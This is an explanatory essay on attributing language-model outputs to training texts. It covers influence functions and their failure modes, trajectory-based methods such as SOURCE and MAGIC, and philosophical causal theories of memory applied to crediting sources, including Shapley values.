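When Merullo and colleagues made an edit that disabled recitation in language models, performance fell by widely varying amounts across tasks, with the losses on facts and arithmetic in the middle of the range. They describe the result as a spectrum. If recitation and abstracted knowledge had separate mechanisms, the edit should have left abstracted knowledge intact. *Don't Forget!* found that memorization and generalization appeared at about the same time early in the training of Pythia models, and that each seemed to depend on the other.

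But a single scale from memory to abstraction doesn't describe these cases well either, because a model can gain one without losing the other. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) trained sets of models that differed only in how strongly training rewarded confident predictions. They planted 50 questions and their answers from each of five standard tests in the training data. As they strengthened the reward, accuracy on the planted questions rose for all six kinds of model on all five tests, while accuracy on unseen questions stayed about the same. The counting sequence doesn't fit on a single scale either, because it can match a training text exactly and also follow a general rule.

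The evidence best fits several kinds of case with no sharp boundaries between them. Outputs differ in how much the prompt or a rule determines them, how closely they depend on one wording, how easily the model can combine them with other knowledge, and how many texts share the parameters behind them. A rare passage and a grammar rule differ in nearly all these ways, so comparing them makes a division into two kinds look natural. Birth dates and arithmetic have some features of both.

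None of this determines how many sources an output has. For example, models in Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed training could usually answer questions about a person after training on a single biography of them.

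## What an influence score measures

Influence functions come from statistics and are the usual way to estimate the effect of removing training data without retraining the model. Frank Hampel described them in 1974 as a way to measure how strongly an estimate depends on each data point, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017.

### From a text to an output

Training adjusts a model's parameters to minimize the average loss over all *N* training texts. Each text has a weight of 1/*N* in that average, and removing a text reduces its weight to zero. An influence function calculates the effect of a very small reduction in weight and scales it up to estimate the effect of removal, on the assumption that the effect is proportional to the reduction.

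Write *L*(*z*, *θ*) for the loss on text *z*, *J*(*θ*) for the average loss, and *θ*<sup>∗</sup> for the parameters that minimize the average. If the weight of *z* falls by *ε*, the best parameters become

$$\theta(\varepsilon) \;=\; \arg\min_{\theta}\,\big[\,J(\theta) - \varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)\,\big]$$

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, because otherwise a small step could lower the loss. Each text still pulls the parameters in some direction, but the pulls cancel out. Reducing the weight of *z* by *ε* leaves a net pull of *ε*∇*L*(*z*, *θ*<sup>∗</sup>), where ∇ is the gradient, and the parameters have to move until the pulls cancel again.

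How far they have to move depends on the Hessian, *H*, a table with a row and a column for every parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which one entry of the gradient changes as one parameter increases. Multiplying *H* by a small movement of the parameters gives the resulting change in the gradient. Multiplying by the inverse, *H*<sup>−1</sup>, does the reverse and gives the movement needed for a particular change in the gradient:

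$$\theta(\varepsilon) - \theta^{*} \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^{*})$$

With only one parameter, this means dividing the imbalance by the curvature. Correcting an imbalance of 2 takes a movement of 0.5 if the curvature is 4, and 20 if the curvature is 0.1. A text can therefore move the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

The last step is to find how this movement changes the output. Let *q* be the query, meaning the output that researchers want to trace, and measure it by its loss. For a small movement, the change in this loss is the gradient of the query's loss multiplied by the movement. Setting *ε* to 1/*N*, which removes *z* completely, gives

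$$L(q,\theta_{\text{without }z}) - L(q,\theta^{*}) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(q,\theta^{*})^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^{*})$$

The left side is the removal effect measured by loss, so a positive value means that *z* supported *q*. Researchers often leave out the factor 1/*N*, which is the same for every text, and call the rest the influence score. The score is high when a parameter change that improves the model's prediction of *z*, adjusted for curvature, would also improve its prediction of *q*. It does not measure whether *z* contains the words of *q* or states the same fact.

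### An example with four numbers

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model has one parameter, *θ*, which is its estimate of a typical value. If the loss on a number *x* is ½(*θ* − *x*)², the best estimate is the mean, 4. At that estimate, the gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so the formula predicts that removing 10 will change the estimate by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

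The formula underestimates the effect of removing 10 because it extrapolates from the first small reduction in weight. If 10 counts *w* times as much as each of the other numbers, the best estimate is (6 + 10*w*)/(3 + *w*). Lowering *w* from 1 to 0.5 moves the estimate from 4 to 3.14, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0 moves the estimate to 2. The second half of the removal has a larger effect because the total weight of the data is smaller by then. The formula uses the initial rate throughout, dividing the gradient of −6 by four data points although only three remain after the removal.

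This error is negligible when one number is removed from a million, because for the mean of *N* numbers the formula gives (*N* − 1)/*N* of the true change. The error is larger when a group is removed, because the fraction of the true change that the formula gives equals the fraction of the data that remains. Removing both 3 and 10 lowers the mean by 2.5, but their two scores together predict a fall of only 1.25.

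Predicting the change in an output, such as the loss on a query, adds a further error. If the query is the number 5, removing 10 raises its loss from 0.5 to 4.5, an increase of 4, but the formula predicts an increase of 1.5. Even with the correct movement of −2, the gradient at the original estimate would predict an increase of only 2, because it doesn't account for the loss getting steeper as the estimate moves away from 5.

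### Where language models break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and its curvature can be zero or negative in some directions. The Hessian has no inverse if the curvature is zero in any direction. Researchers therefore usually replace it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation whose curvature is never negative, and add a small constant *λ* to the curvature in every direction. This damping makes the inverse possible but limits how far a text can move the parameters in nearly flat directions, so the scores depend partly on the choice of *λ*.

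The derivation also assumes that the parameters start at a minimum of the training loss, where the training texts' pulls on them cancel. Developers stop training language models before reaching a minimum, so the pulls don't cancel even in the original model. If developers resumed training without one text, most of the change in the parameters could come from the extra training rather than from removing the text.

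Finally, the derivation assumes a small change, such as removing one document among billions. An auditor may instead want to know the effect of removing every sentence about Warsaw or every book by one author. The usual estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores. For redundant texts, that sum can be close to zero even if removing the whole group would remove the fact from the model.

### A different question from retraining

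Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each broken assumption matters. For several kinds of model, they picked 20 random training examples, retrained the model without each one in turn, and compared the results with the influence estimates. The two agreed closely for logistic regression, a simple convex model, but not for neural networks.

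The researchers split the disagreement into five parts. The first arises because influence functions describe changes close to the finished model, whereas retraining starts again from the initial parameters. The second comes from damping, which keeps the parameters near their old values. The third arises because the finished model has not reached a minimum. The last two come from extrapolating in a straight line and from approximating the inverse. The first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement in every neural network they tested.

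The calculation was therefore fairly accurate, but for a different quantity, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If *θ*<sub>s</sub> are the parameters of the finished model, the PBRF is

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}(\varepsilon) \;=\; \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta_s) \;-\; \varepsilon\,L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2\right]$$

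*D<sub>i</sub>* measures how far the model's prediction on training example *i* has moved from the finished model's prediction, so the first term keeps the model's other predictions from changing much. The middle term favors parameters that predict *z* worse, and the last term keeps the parameters close to *θ*<sub>s</sub>.

Retraining without one sentence about Warsaw shows what the model would have learned from the rest of the training data. The PBRF starts with a model that has already learned that Warsaw is Poland's capital. It shows what else would change if the model became slightly worse at predicting that sentence while its predictions on all the training texts, including the other sentences about Warsaw, changed as little as possible.

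Bae and colleagues compared the estimates with each alternative on five networks that classify handwritten digits. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the deleted examples in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Network | Retraining from the initial parameters | Further training from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
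| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, each correlation is imprecise, but the contrast between the first and last columns is too consistent to be due to chance. The evidence on language is thinner because the only language models in the study were two-layer transformers. For these, the largest part of the disagreement came from stopping training before it reached a minimum.

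Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, and may even be preferable when retraining mostly shows the effect of training for longer. This is reasonable for debugging, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model would have known a fact without a particular source, because that question is about retraining.

Other researchers have adopted the new interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, presents its scores as approximations of the PBRF. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges group scores against the PBRF rather than against retraining, so good agreement with the PBRF would not show that the scores predict the results of retraining. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect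 Evidence?*, also interpret their scores as responses of the trained model, but they then retrained to check that the highest-scoring sentences mattered as a group.

### Approximating the curvature

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10<sup>18</sup> entries, which is far too large to store, let alone invert. The most widely used approximation for large models is EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It treats each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian still has 10<sup>12</sup> entries. EK-FAC approximates that part using two tables of a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The eigenvalue correction then adjusts the curvature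 along directions computed from these tables.

This makes the inverse practical to compute, but the simplifications introduce an error that more computation can't remove. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) start from the EK-FAC estimate and refine it over a few hundred more steps. On a convolutional network, plain EK-FAC scores correlated at 0.25 with the results of actual retraining. The refined scores, averaged over several trained models, reached 0.6. Part of the poor record of influence functions therefore comes from inaccurate computation rather than the theory, although Bae and colleagues had found this to be a minor part of the problem in their networks.

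TRAK reduces the computation in another way. It treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters, which turns the problem into one much like logistic regression. It then compresses each gradient by random projection. Each entry in the compressed gradient is a randomly weighted sum of all the original entries, and with enough entries, gradients that pointed in similar directions still do. TRAK repeats this for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and averages the scores.

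According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), the straight-line assumption causes substantial errors in the scores, but TRAK can still distinguish highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too far can destroy that ability. The proofs only cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they are only a guide to how TRAK behaves on large networks.

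Even when the inverse is quick to compute, finding the most influential texts means calculating a gradient for every candidate, which takes about as much computation as a pass over the whole collection. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore searched samples of about five million sentences. They also divided each gradient by its length, so that a few texts with very large gradients wouldn't top every list.

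Rescaling changes the score from an estimate of how much the loss would rise without a text to a measure of only how closely two gradients align in direction. It is still useful because, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* points out, the gradient for a token shrinks towards zero as the model's predicted probability for that token approaches one. A passage that the model has memorized perfectly therefore has a tiny gradient, so an unscaled score can rank it low even when the model is reproducing it.

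### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model, so they can't take account of when the model trained on a text. Unrolled differentiation follows the effect of a text through the training run instead. In the simplest kind of training, each step subtracts the gradient multiplied by a small number called the learning rate. Suppose developers leave text *z* out of step *t*. The parameters after that step differ slightly from those in the original run, and each later step changes the difference. At the end of training, after *T* steps, the loss on the query has changed by approximately

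$$\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}\big(I-\eta_s H_s\big)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

where *η* is the learning rate, *H<sub>s</sub>* is the curvature at step *s*, and *I* leaves the difference unchanged. If the learning rate multiplied by the curvature is 0.1 in some direction, each step removes a tenth of the difference in that direction, and only about 35% is left after ten steps. In a flat direction the difference survives to the end.

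Unrolled differentiation doesn't need a convex loss or a model trained to a minimum, but computing it directly requires the parameters from every training step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduced an approximation called SOURCE, which needed only six saved copies of the model in their experiments. It divides the training run into segments and assumes that gradients and curvature behave similarly throughout each one. The segments can also represent different stages of training. This matters when a model learned a fact in pretraining and was then fine-tuned, because an ordinary influence function would assume that the final parameters are optimal for both sets of data. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models trained in stages or stopped early.

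*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations by calculating the derivative through the entire training run exactly. It uses a procedure from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that works backwards from the output and reconstructs each stage of training as needed, so it doesn't have to keep every step in memory. Each calculation scores every training text for a single output and takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Olmo 3 took about 47 days to train, so tracing one output would occupy the same cluster for roughly 140 to 235 days.

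MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in a text's weight has a predictable effect on the result. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so researchers may have to modify them. One workaround is to start the calculation a few hundred steps into training, but the scores then leave out anything the model learned from texts before that point.

### How well the scores predict retraining

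The usual test of an influence score's accuracy is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove many random groups of training examples, retrain the model without each group, and measure the change in the output. They predict each change by adding up the influence scores of the removed examples. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, averaged over many outputs.

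The figures below are for removing 1% of the data. They come from Ilyas and Engstrom and from *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the test of MAGIC and looked for a way to trace many outputs with less compute.

| Model | Data in the test | Method | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 image classifier | 50,000 small photographs | TRAK and EK-FAC | About 0.25 |
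| ResNet-9 image classifier | 50,000 small photographs | MAGIC | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| GPT-2-style model, 92 million parameters | 2,048 chunks of children's stories, for fine-tuning | MAGIC | 0.995 |
| GPT-2-style model, 92 million parameters | 2,048 chunks of children's stories, for fine-tuning | SPELL, 50 calculations for 500 outputs | 0.39 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Instructions, for fine-tuning a LoRA adapter | TRAK and EK-FAC | No better than chance |
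| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Instructions, for fine-tuning a LoRA adapter | MAGIC | 0.97 |

SPELL is one of two methods that Chen and colleagues propose. A single backward calculation can trace a weighted mixture of outputs as easily as one output, so SPELL traces well-chosen mixtures and estimates the individual scores from them. Doubling the number of calculations to 100 raised the correlation on the language model from 0.39 to 0.55. That is better than the alternatives achieve with the same amount of computation, but far below MAGIC. Only researchers with enough computing power to run a full calculation for each output can therefore get the near-perfect figures.

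Exact derivatives don't remove the error in the four-number example either, because MAGIC still extrapolates in a straight line. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ResNet-9, MAGIC's correlation fell from 0.91 when they removed 1% of the data to 0.78 when they removed 5%. On the language model, it stayed above 0.99.

A high score on this test is weaker evidence about redundant facts than it seems. Removing a random 1% of a collection removes only about 1% of the sentences about Warsaw, and the model still learns from the rest that Warsaw is Poland's capital. The test therefore checks the combined effect of many small, scattered removals, and almost never the effect of removing everything that teaches one fact. None of the tests in the table covers the pretraining of a large language model. The largest model had 2 billion parameters, and the researchers traced only its fine-tuning.

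Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, looked for the sources of error in methods that follow the training run. The biggest avoidable error came from formulas that assumed plain gradient steps. Developers almost always train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. Leaving a text out of one step therefore also changes the averages that later steps use. The researchers derived a version of the formula for AdamW and tested both versions by leaving one example out of one training step, repeating the rest of the run unchanged, and comparing the real effects with the predicted ones.

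| Model | Plain formula, highest learning rate | AdamW formula, highest learning rate | Plain formula, lowest learning rate | AdamW formula, lowest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, digits | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

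The corrected formula did better everywhere, but its accuracy still depended heavily on the learning rate. The straight-line approximation adds a small error at each step, larger steps add larger errors, and the errors accumulate until the end of the run. On the digit networks, the AdamW formula ranked examples from the last few steps almost perfectly and examples from early steps much less accurately. If the same holds for pretraining, which involves far more steps, the method will be least reliable for the texts a model trained on first. Deng and colleagues did not test models above 1 billion parameters.

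These correlations are not directly comparable with MAGIC's. Deng and colleagues predicted the effect of single examples using an approximate curvature, while MAGIC predicted the effect of random groups of examples using an exact derivative and training procedures chosen to be smooth.

### Retraining as a random process

The tests by MAGIC and by Deng and colleagues fix the initial parameters and the order of the texts, so they measure how one particular training run would have gone with different data. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution, and argue that people often want to know about the specific model they have rather than an average over models nobody has trained. But Nadkarni and colleagues found that it is difficult to repeat a large model's training run exactly.

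If the initial parameters and the order of the training data vary, removing a text changes the probability of each possible model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define a text's effect as the difference between the distributions produced by training with and without it. The removal effect used so far is the difference between the averages of these distributions. Researchers could also compare their spreads, or use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to match the other.

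The choice of measure can change which text counts as most influential. In one small experiment, researchers trained networks to fit a curve through a set of points. Removing one point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A different point had the largest effect on the average. Similarly, a text about Warsaw could have little effect on the average probability of the right answer but make that probability more consistent between runs.

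This approach also justifies influence functions better than the convex derivation does. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function, apart from a component in completely flat directions, if training runs long enough with shrinking steps and settles quickly enough into a local minimum. The proof allows the loss to have many minima. Researchers can therefore train several models on the full data, shift each one by its own influence estimate, and treat the shifted models as approximate samples of the models that retraining without the text would produce. On a small regression task, predictions from unrolled differentiation and influence functions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. Language model training stops well before the point the proof describes, so the result is only suggestive for those models.

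The low correlations with leave-one-out retraining may arise because the estimates are poor, or because the retrained models differ so much by chance that one run reveals little about the effect of one example. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise in small image classifiers. For each training image, they compared 50 models trained with it and 50 trained without it, taking five saved copies from each of ten runs. They tested whether the image's effect on each test image differed from zero.

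With a training set of 150 digits, the average p-value was 0.33 when the initial parameters varied and 0.025 when only the order of the data varied. With 500 photographs, the averages were 0.69 and 0.49, so most effects were indistinguishable from chance. The true p-values may be higher, because the test treated all 2,500 pairings of a model trained with a given image and a model trained without it as independent observations. Few pairs of training and test images showed a stable effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for those that do.

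An effect smaller than the noise can still be real, but confirming it takes many runs. Suppose the log-probability of "Warsaw" typically varies by 0.1 from run to run, and one sentence raises its average by 0.001. To make that difference twice as large as its standard error, researchers would need about 80,000 runs with the sentence and another 80,000 without it. If removing a group of sentences lowered the average by 0.1, eight runs with the group and eight without it would be enough.

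## When one sentence can be credited with what a model knows

Philosophers of memory face a problem much like training-data attribution. They ask what makes a memory the memory of one particular event when many similar events may have shaped it.

The best-known answer comes from C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher's paper *Remembering* (1966), which founded the causal theory of memory. They argued that people remember an event only if they observed it, now represent it with reasonable accuracy, and do so because they observed it. In *Beyond the causal theory?*, Michaelian and Robins show why the last condition matters with the example of Roger, who sees a magic show and then loses all memory of his past in an accident. He later makes up a story that happens to match the show in every detail. Roger saw the show and his story is accurate, but he isn't remembering, because having seen the show did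 not cause him to come up with the story.

The definition of verbatim recall has the same three parts. A model that would have continued the ten times table anyway is in the same position as Roger.

However, a causal link is not always enough. In *Propping up the Causal Theory*, Langland-Hassan retells Martin and Deutscher's example of Kent, who has an accident, describes it to his friend Gray, and then loses his memory of it in a second accident. Gray tells him what happened. Kent later forgets this conversation and believes he remembers the first accident. The first accident did cause his present account, since without it Gray would have had nothing to tell him. But Kent has relearned the event instead of remembering it.

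Martin and Deutscher therefore required the causal link to run through a memory trace, a state that the experience produces in a person and that lasts until it helps produce the memory. They also required the trace to carry the content of the memory. Otherwise, a person could count as remembering even if the experience had only left them ready to believe anything about the past and a friend had then supplied all the details. Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, take this to mean that the trace must have at least as many features as there are details the person can report.

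### The argument from distributed traces

The philosopher Sarah Robins argued in 2016 that the causal theory conflicts with a popular view of how brains store memories. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To remember an event, a person must represent it because of a trace that the experience of the event produced.
2. The trace can settle which event the person is remembering only if it came from that event alone.
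3. In a distributed network, experiences change the same connections, so many events shape each trace.
4. Traces that many events have shaped do not have separate causal histories.
5. Therefore, if human memory is a distributed network, its traces can't settle which event a person is remembering.

Robins writes, in a passage quoted by Langland-Hassan, that "Distributed traces do not have individually distinguishable causal histories". If Kent's accident and Gray's story both adjusted the same connections, nothing in the network would show which was responsible for what Kent now believes. Robins wanted to show philosophers who accepted both distributed storage and the causal theory that the two are hard to reconcile, and did not claim that memory is distributed.

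Storing each trace in its own place in the brain would not remove the difficulty. Michaelian and Robins point out that several experiences can shape one stored trace, and that several traces can contribute to one memory. A memory may therefore have causal links to events that the person isn't remembering.

### Replies to the argument

According to one reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a network can blend memories in storage and still produce a definite pattern of activity when it recalls one, and this pattern could represent a single event. But the recalled memory can still lack a definite source. The child who kept only a running total of what people had said about Poland's capital also gave a definite answer, but no one could tell from the total who had supplied it.

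Other philosophers have tried to redefine the memory trace. Sutton and O'Brien, in *Distributed traces and the causal theory of constructive memory*, argue that distributed traces can have content and are compatible with a causal theory. *The Constructive Trace Theory of Memory*, a dissertation, treats "memory trace" as a label for the kind of causal connection that remembering involves, so a trace doesn't have to be a separate object in the brain.

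Langland-Hassan accepts that many events shape each trace and looks for the causal link elsewhere, starting from what the paper calls forgetting through repetition. Langland-Hassan made saag paneer once, six months ago, and remembers it. Langland-Hassan first made steel-cut oatmeal only three months ago but has made it about once a week since, and can picture the first time accurately but no longer remember it.

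Langland-Hassan suggests that the brain keeps reusable "props", such as a representation of one's kitchen, and improves them with each use. If it kept a separate recording of each occasion, it is unclear why later breakfasts should make the memory of the first one inaccessible. Each new recording doesn't seem to replace the last either, because then someone who had watched *The Godfather* fifteen times would know it no better than someone who had watched it once.

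A separate belief connects the props to one occasion, in this case the belief that one has made saag paneer only once. Making the dish produced this belief, which later helps produce the memory. Making it again would remove the belief, which would explain the forgetting. For events that happen often, Langland-Hassan proposes a temporary feeling of ease. People who have just locked their front door find it easy to picture themselves locking it, and unconsciously take this ease as a sign that they did so recently. Langland-Hassan offers both mechanisms only as possibilities.

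A language model has no obvious equivalent of a person's belief that they once did something. Its output may attribute a line to Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", but the model could have learned this from any page that prints the line beside the title. The poem's title is a separate piece of knowledge and doesn't identify the training document from which the model learned the line.

Some theories drop the causal condition. Kourken Michaelian's simulation theory treats remembering as imagining one's own past with a mental system that is usually accurate. The system need not use any information from the event. Jordi Fernández's functionalist theory requires that a memory be the sort of state that past experience tends to cause, but allows exceptions in particular cases.

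Sutton and Windhorst describe a case that makes the causal condition look less attractive. A witness sees a car crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue. After somebody mentions that the car was green, the witness remembers it as green. The memory is now more accurate, but because of something outside the original experience. Langland-Hassan, however, objects that the simulation theory makes remembering too easy. Suppose an exercise log shows that you went running 459 days ago, and you have owned the same shoes for two years. You can picture yourself tying them that day, probably accurately, and the theory seems to imply that you remember it.

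Attribution needs the causal condition whichever side is right about memory. The simulation theory could explain why a model's answer is trustworthy, but which text produced the answer is a causal question.

### Which premises hold for a language model

The first premise is about remembering events, so it doesn't apply to abstracted knowledge. A model can know that Warsaw is the capital of Poland without representing any occasion when it trained on that fact. A similar premise applies only to verbatim recall, which is defined partly by a causal link to the text.

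The third premise is largely true of language models, because all training texts adjust the same parameters. But Merullo and colleagues suppressed most recitation while leaving reasoning nearly intact, so some directions in the parameters matter much more for particular memorized texts than for general abilities.

Many training texts may have shaped even a clearly separate part of a model. Budding (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, although Davies denied that neural networks could. One of Davies's requirements is, roughly, that a single internal state must be the common cause of a family of related responses. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a change in which a model stops relying on memorized facts and develops a compact circuit that connects them, though it may also use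 other mechanisms in parallel. If researchers found such a circuit for capital cities, they would know where the model keeps this knowledge, but thousands of texts might have shaped the circuit.

The fourth premise also holds if researchers have only the finished parameters. But a model's developers may also have the training data, and can retrain the model without a particular text. De Brigard (2020), in *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces*, shows why this matters, using James Woodward's theory that a cause is something one could alter to change its effect. De Brigard imagines two friends who watch a boat capsize, only one of whom remembers it later. To explain the difference, we need to find something between the event and the memory that an experimenter could in principle have altered, such as the brain's consolidation of the memory.

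With a language model, the experimenter can leave a text out of training. If this changes the model's output, the text was a cause of that output, whether or not it left a separate trace.

Retraining also distinguishes direct learning from something like Kent's relearning. Suppose a training collection contains a novel and a review that quotes it. The novel led to the review, much as Kent's accident led to Gray's story. Removing the novel leaves the review, so the removal effect covers only what the model learned from the novel itself. A publisher who also wanted credit for the quotation in the review would have to ask for both to be removed.

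The example of the suggestible state is harder to deal with. Questions about other people helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models give birthdays, so those questions have a removal effect, even though none of them contains the birthdays in the test. A removal effect shows that a text helped produce an answer, but not that it supplied the information. To call a text the origin of a fact in that stronger sense, an auditor should check both that it states the fact and that removing it makes a difference.

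Backup causes are another difficulty. Martin and Deutscher held that an experience can be "operative" in producing a memory even if the same result "would have been obtained at the same time by another method". By that standard, one sentence about Warsaw could be a real cause of a model's answer even though thousands of others would have been enough without it. Training on the sentence moved the parameters toward that answer, but retraining without it would leave the answer unchanged.

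De Brigard concedes that backup causes are a problem for Woodward's theory, as for practically every other theory of causation, and suggests intervening on the suspected backup as well. For training data, this means removing the other sentences too. The experiment can then show that the sentences caused the answer as a group, but it can't single out one of them. If the sentences are interchangeable, there may be nothing more to discover.

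### When a model needs two texts together

Joint dependence causes the opposite error. Suppose one training text says that Anna is taller than Ben, another says that Ben is taller than Carla, and no text compares Anna with Carla. Dai and colleagues found that models often fail to combine such facts, but suppose this model succeeds and answers that Anna is taller than Carla.

The model scores 1 if it reliably gives the right answer and 0 if it has to guess. It scores 1 with both texts and 0 with either one alone, so each text has a removal effect of 1. Removing both texts also lowers the score by only 1, so the two separate effects add up to twice the combined effect. If the answer earned money and each author were paid the amount lost by removing their text, the developer would owe twice what the answer earned.

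Shapley values avoid this double counting. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. Imagine adding the texts to the training data one at a time, retraining after each, and crediting each text with the change that follows its arrival. A text's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If *N* is the set of *n* texts that share the credit, and *v(S)* is the model's score when it trains on the texts in *S* along with the rest of the collection, the value of text *i* is

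$$\phi_i \;=\; \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the texts in *S* arrive before text *i*.

The two texts about height can be added in either order. The first text added leaves the score at 0, and the second raises it to 1. Each text therefore gets credit of 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, ½.

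Two redundant texts, either of which is enough to teach a fact, get the same values, because whichever comes first gets all the credit and each comes first half the time. The table compares these cases with a third, in which each text independently raises the score by ½.

| Relation between the two texts | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing both | Effect of adding one when the other is absent | Shapley value of each |
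|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Each contributes half | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley values always add up to the total, but they are identical in all three rows, so someone who knew only these values could not predict whether removing one text would eliminate the answer, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

Counterfactual memorization can show whether a model needs both of two texts or could learn from either one, if researchers vary how much of the data each model trains on. If each text enters a training run with probability *r* and the model needs both, training on one helps only when the other is present, so each text's score is *r*. If either text is enough, training on one helps only when the other is absent, so each score is 1 − *r*. The scores are the same at *r* = 0.5, but at *r* = 0.25 they are 0.25 when both texts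 are needed and 0.75 when either is enough. Averaging over all inclusion rates from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, which is 0.5 in both cases and so can't distinguish them.

### What a division of credit means

Shapley values are the only shares that satisfy four rules. The shares must add up to the total, texts that play the same role must get equal shares, a text that never changes anything must get nothing, and if two scores are added together, a text's shares must add up too. These rules are reasonable for a payment scheme, but they express a view about fairness. An experiment can measure how a model performs with different sets of texts, but it can't show that equal shares are the right way to divide the result.

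The shares also depend on what counts as one text. Suppose two publishers each have one sentence that states a fact, and either sentence is enough. Each publisher gets ½. If the first publisher's sentence appears twice and each copy counts as a separate text, each of the three texts gets ⅓, so the first publisher gets ⅔.

Copying has the opposite effect when a text is useful only in combination with another. If the sentence about Anna and Ben appears twice and the one about Ben and Carla once, the two copies get 1/6 each and the other sentence gets ⅔. Together, the copies get ⅓, down from ½ for a single copy, although the model needs the comparison between Anna and Ben just as much.

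A similar choice is whether to credit the rest of the training data, since a model trained only on the two sentences about height would not understand the question. The calculation above leaves the rest of the data in place and divides between the two sentences the credit for what they added to a model that already knew English. If the rest of the data counts as a third participant that the model also needs, each participant gets ⅓. Either calculation is correct, depending on whether the credit should also cover the model's knowledge of English.

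Computing exact Shapley values is impractical for more than a few texts because each combination of texts needs at least one training run, and 20 texts have more than a million combinations. Researchers can instead sample some of the orders in which texts are added, but this adds sampling error to the noise from training.

If 10,000 sentences are each enough to teach a model the capital of Poland, each has a Shapley value of 1/10,000, which is its share of the credit under the chosen rules. This value doesn't mean that the model would be slightly less sure of the answer without the sentence, or that the sentence supplied one ten-thousandth of the knowledge.

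### Conditions for crediting a single sentence

Attribution to a single sentence is well defined when four conditions hold. The auditor must specify the behaviour and what to contrast it with, and must fix a rule for near-duplicates. Removing the sentence must change the behaviour by more than the noise from retraining. The sentence and the other candidates must also have little redundancy or joint dependence.

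The contrast matters because different texts can explain why a model output "Warsaw" instead of "Kraków" and why it output an answer instead of "I don't know". Sentences about Poland probably explain the first, while examples of helpful answers from fine-tuning may explain the second. Similarly, preferring "the boy hurt himself" to "the boy hurt herself" requires knowledge of gender. Preferring it to "the boy hurt him", when the boy is the one who got hurt, requires knowing when English uses a reflexive pronoun.

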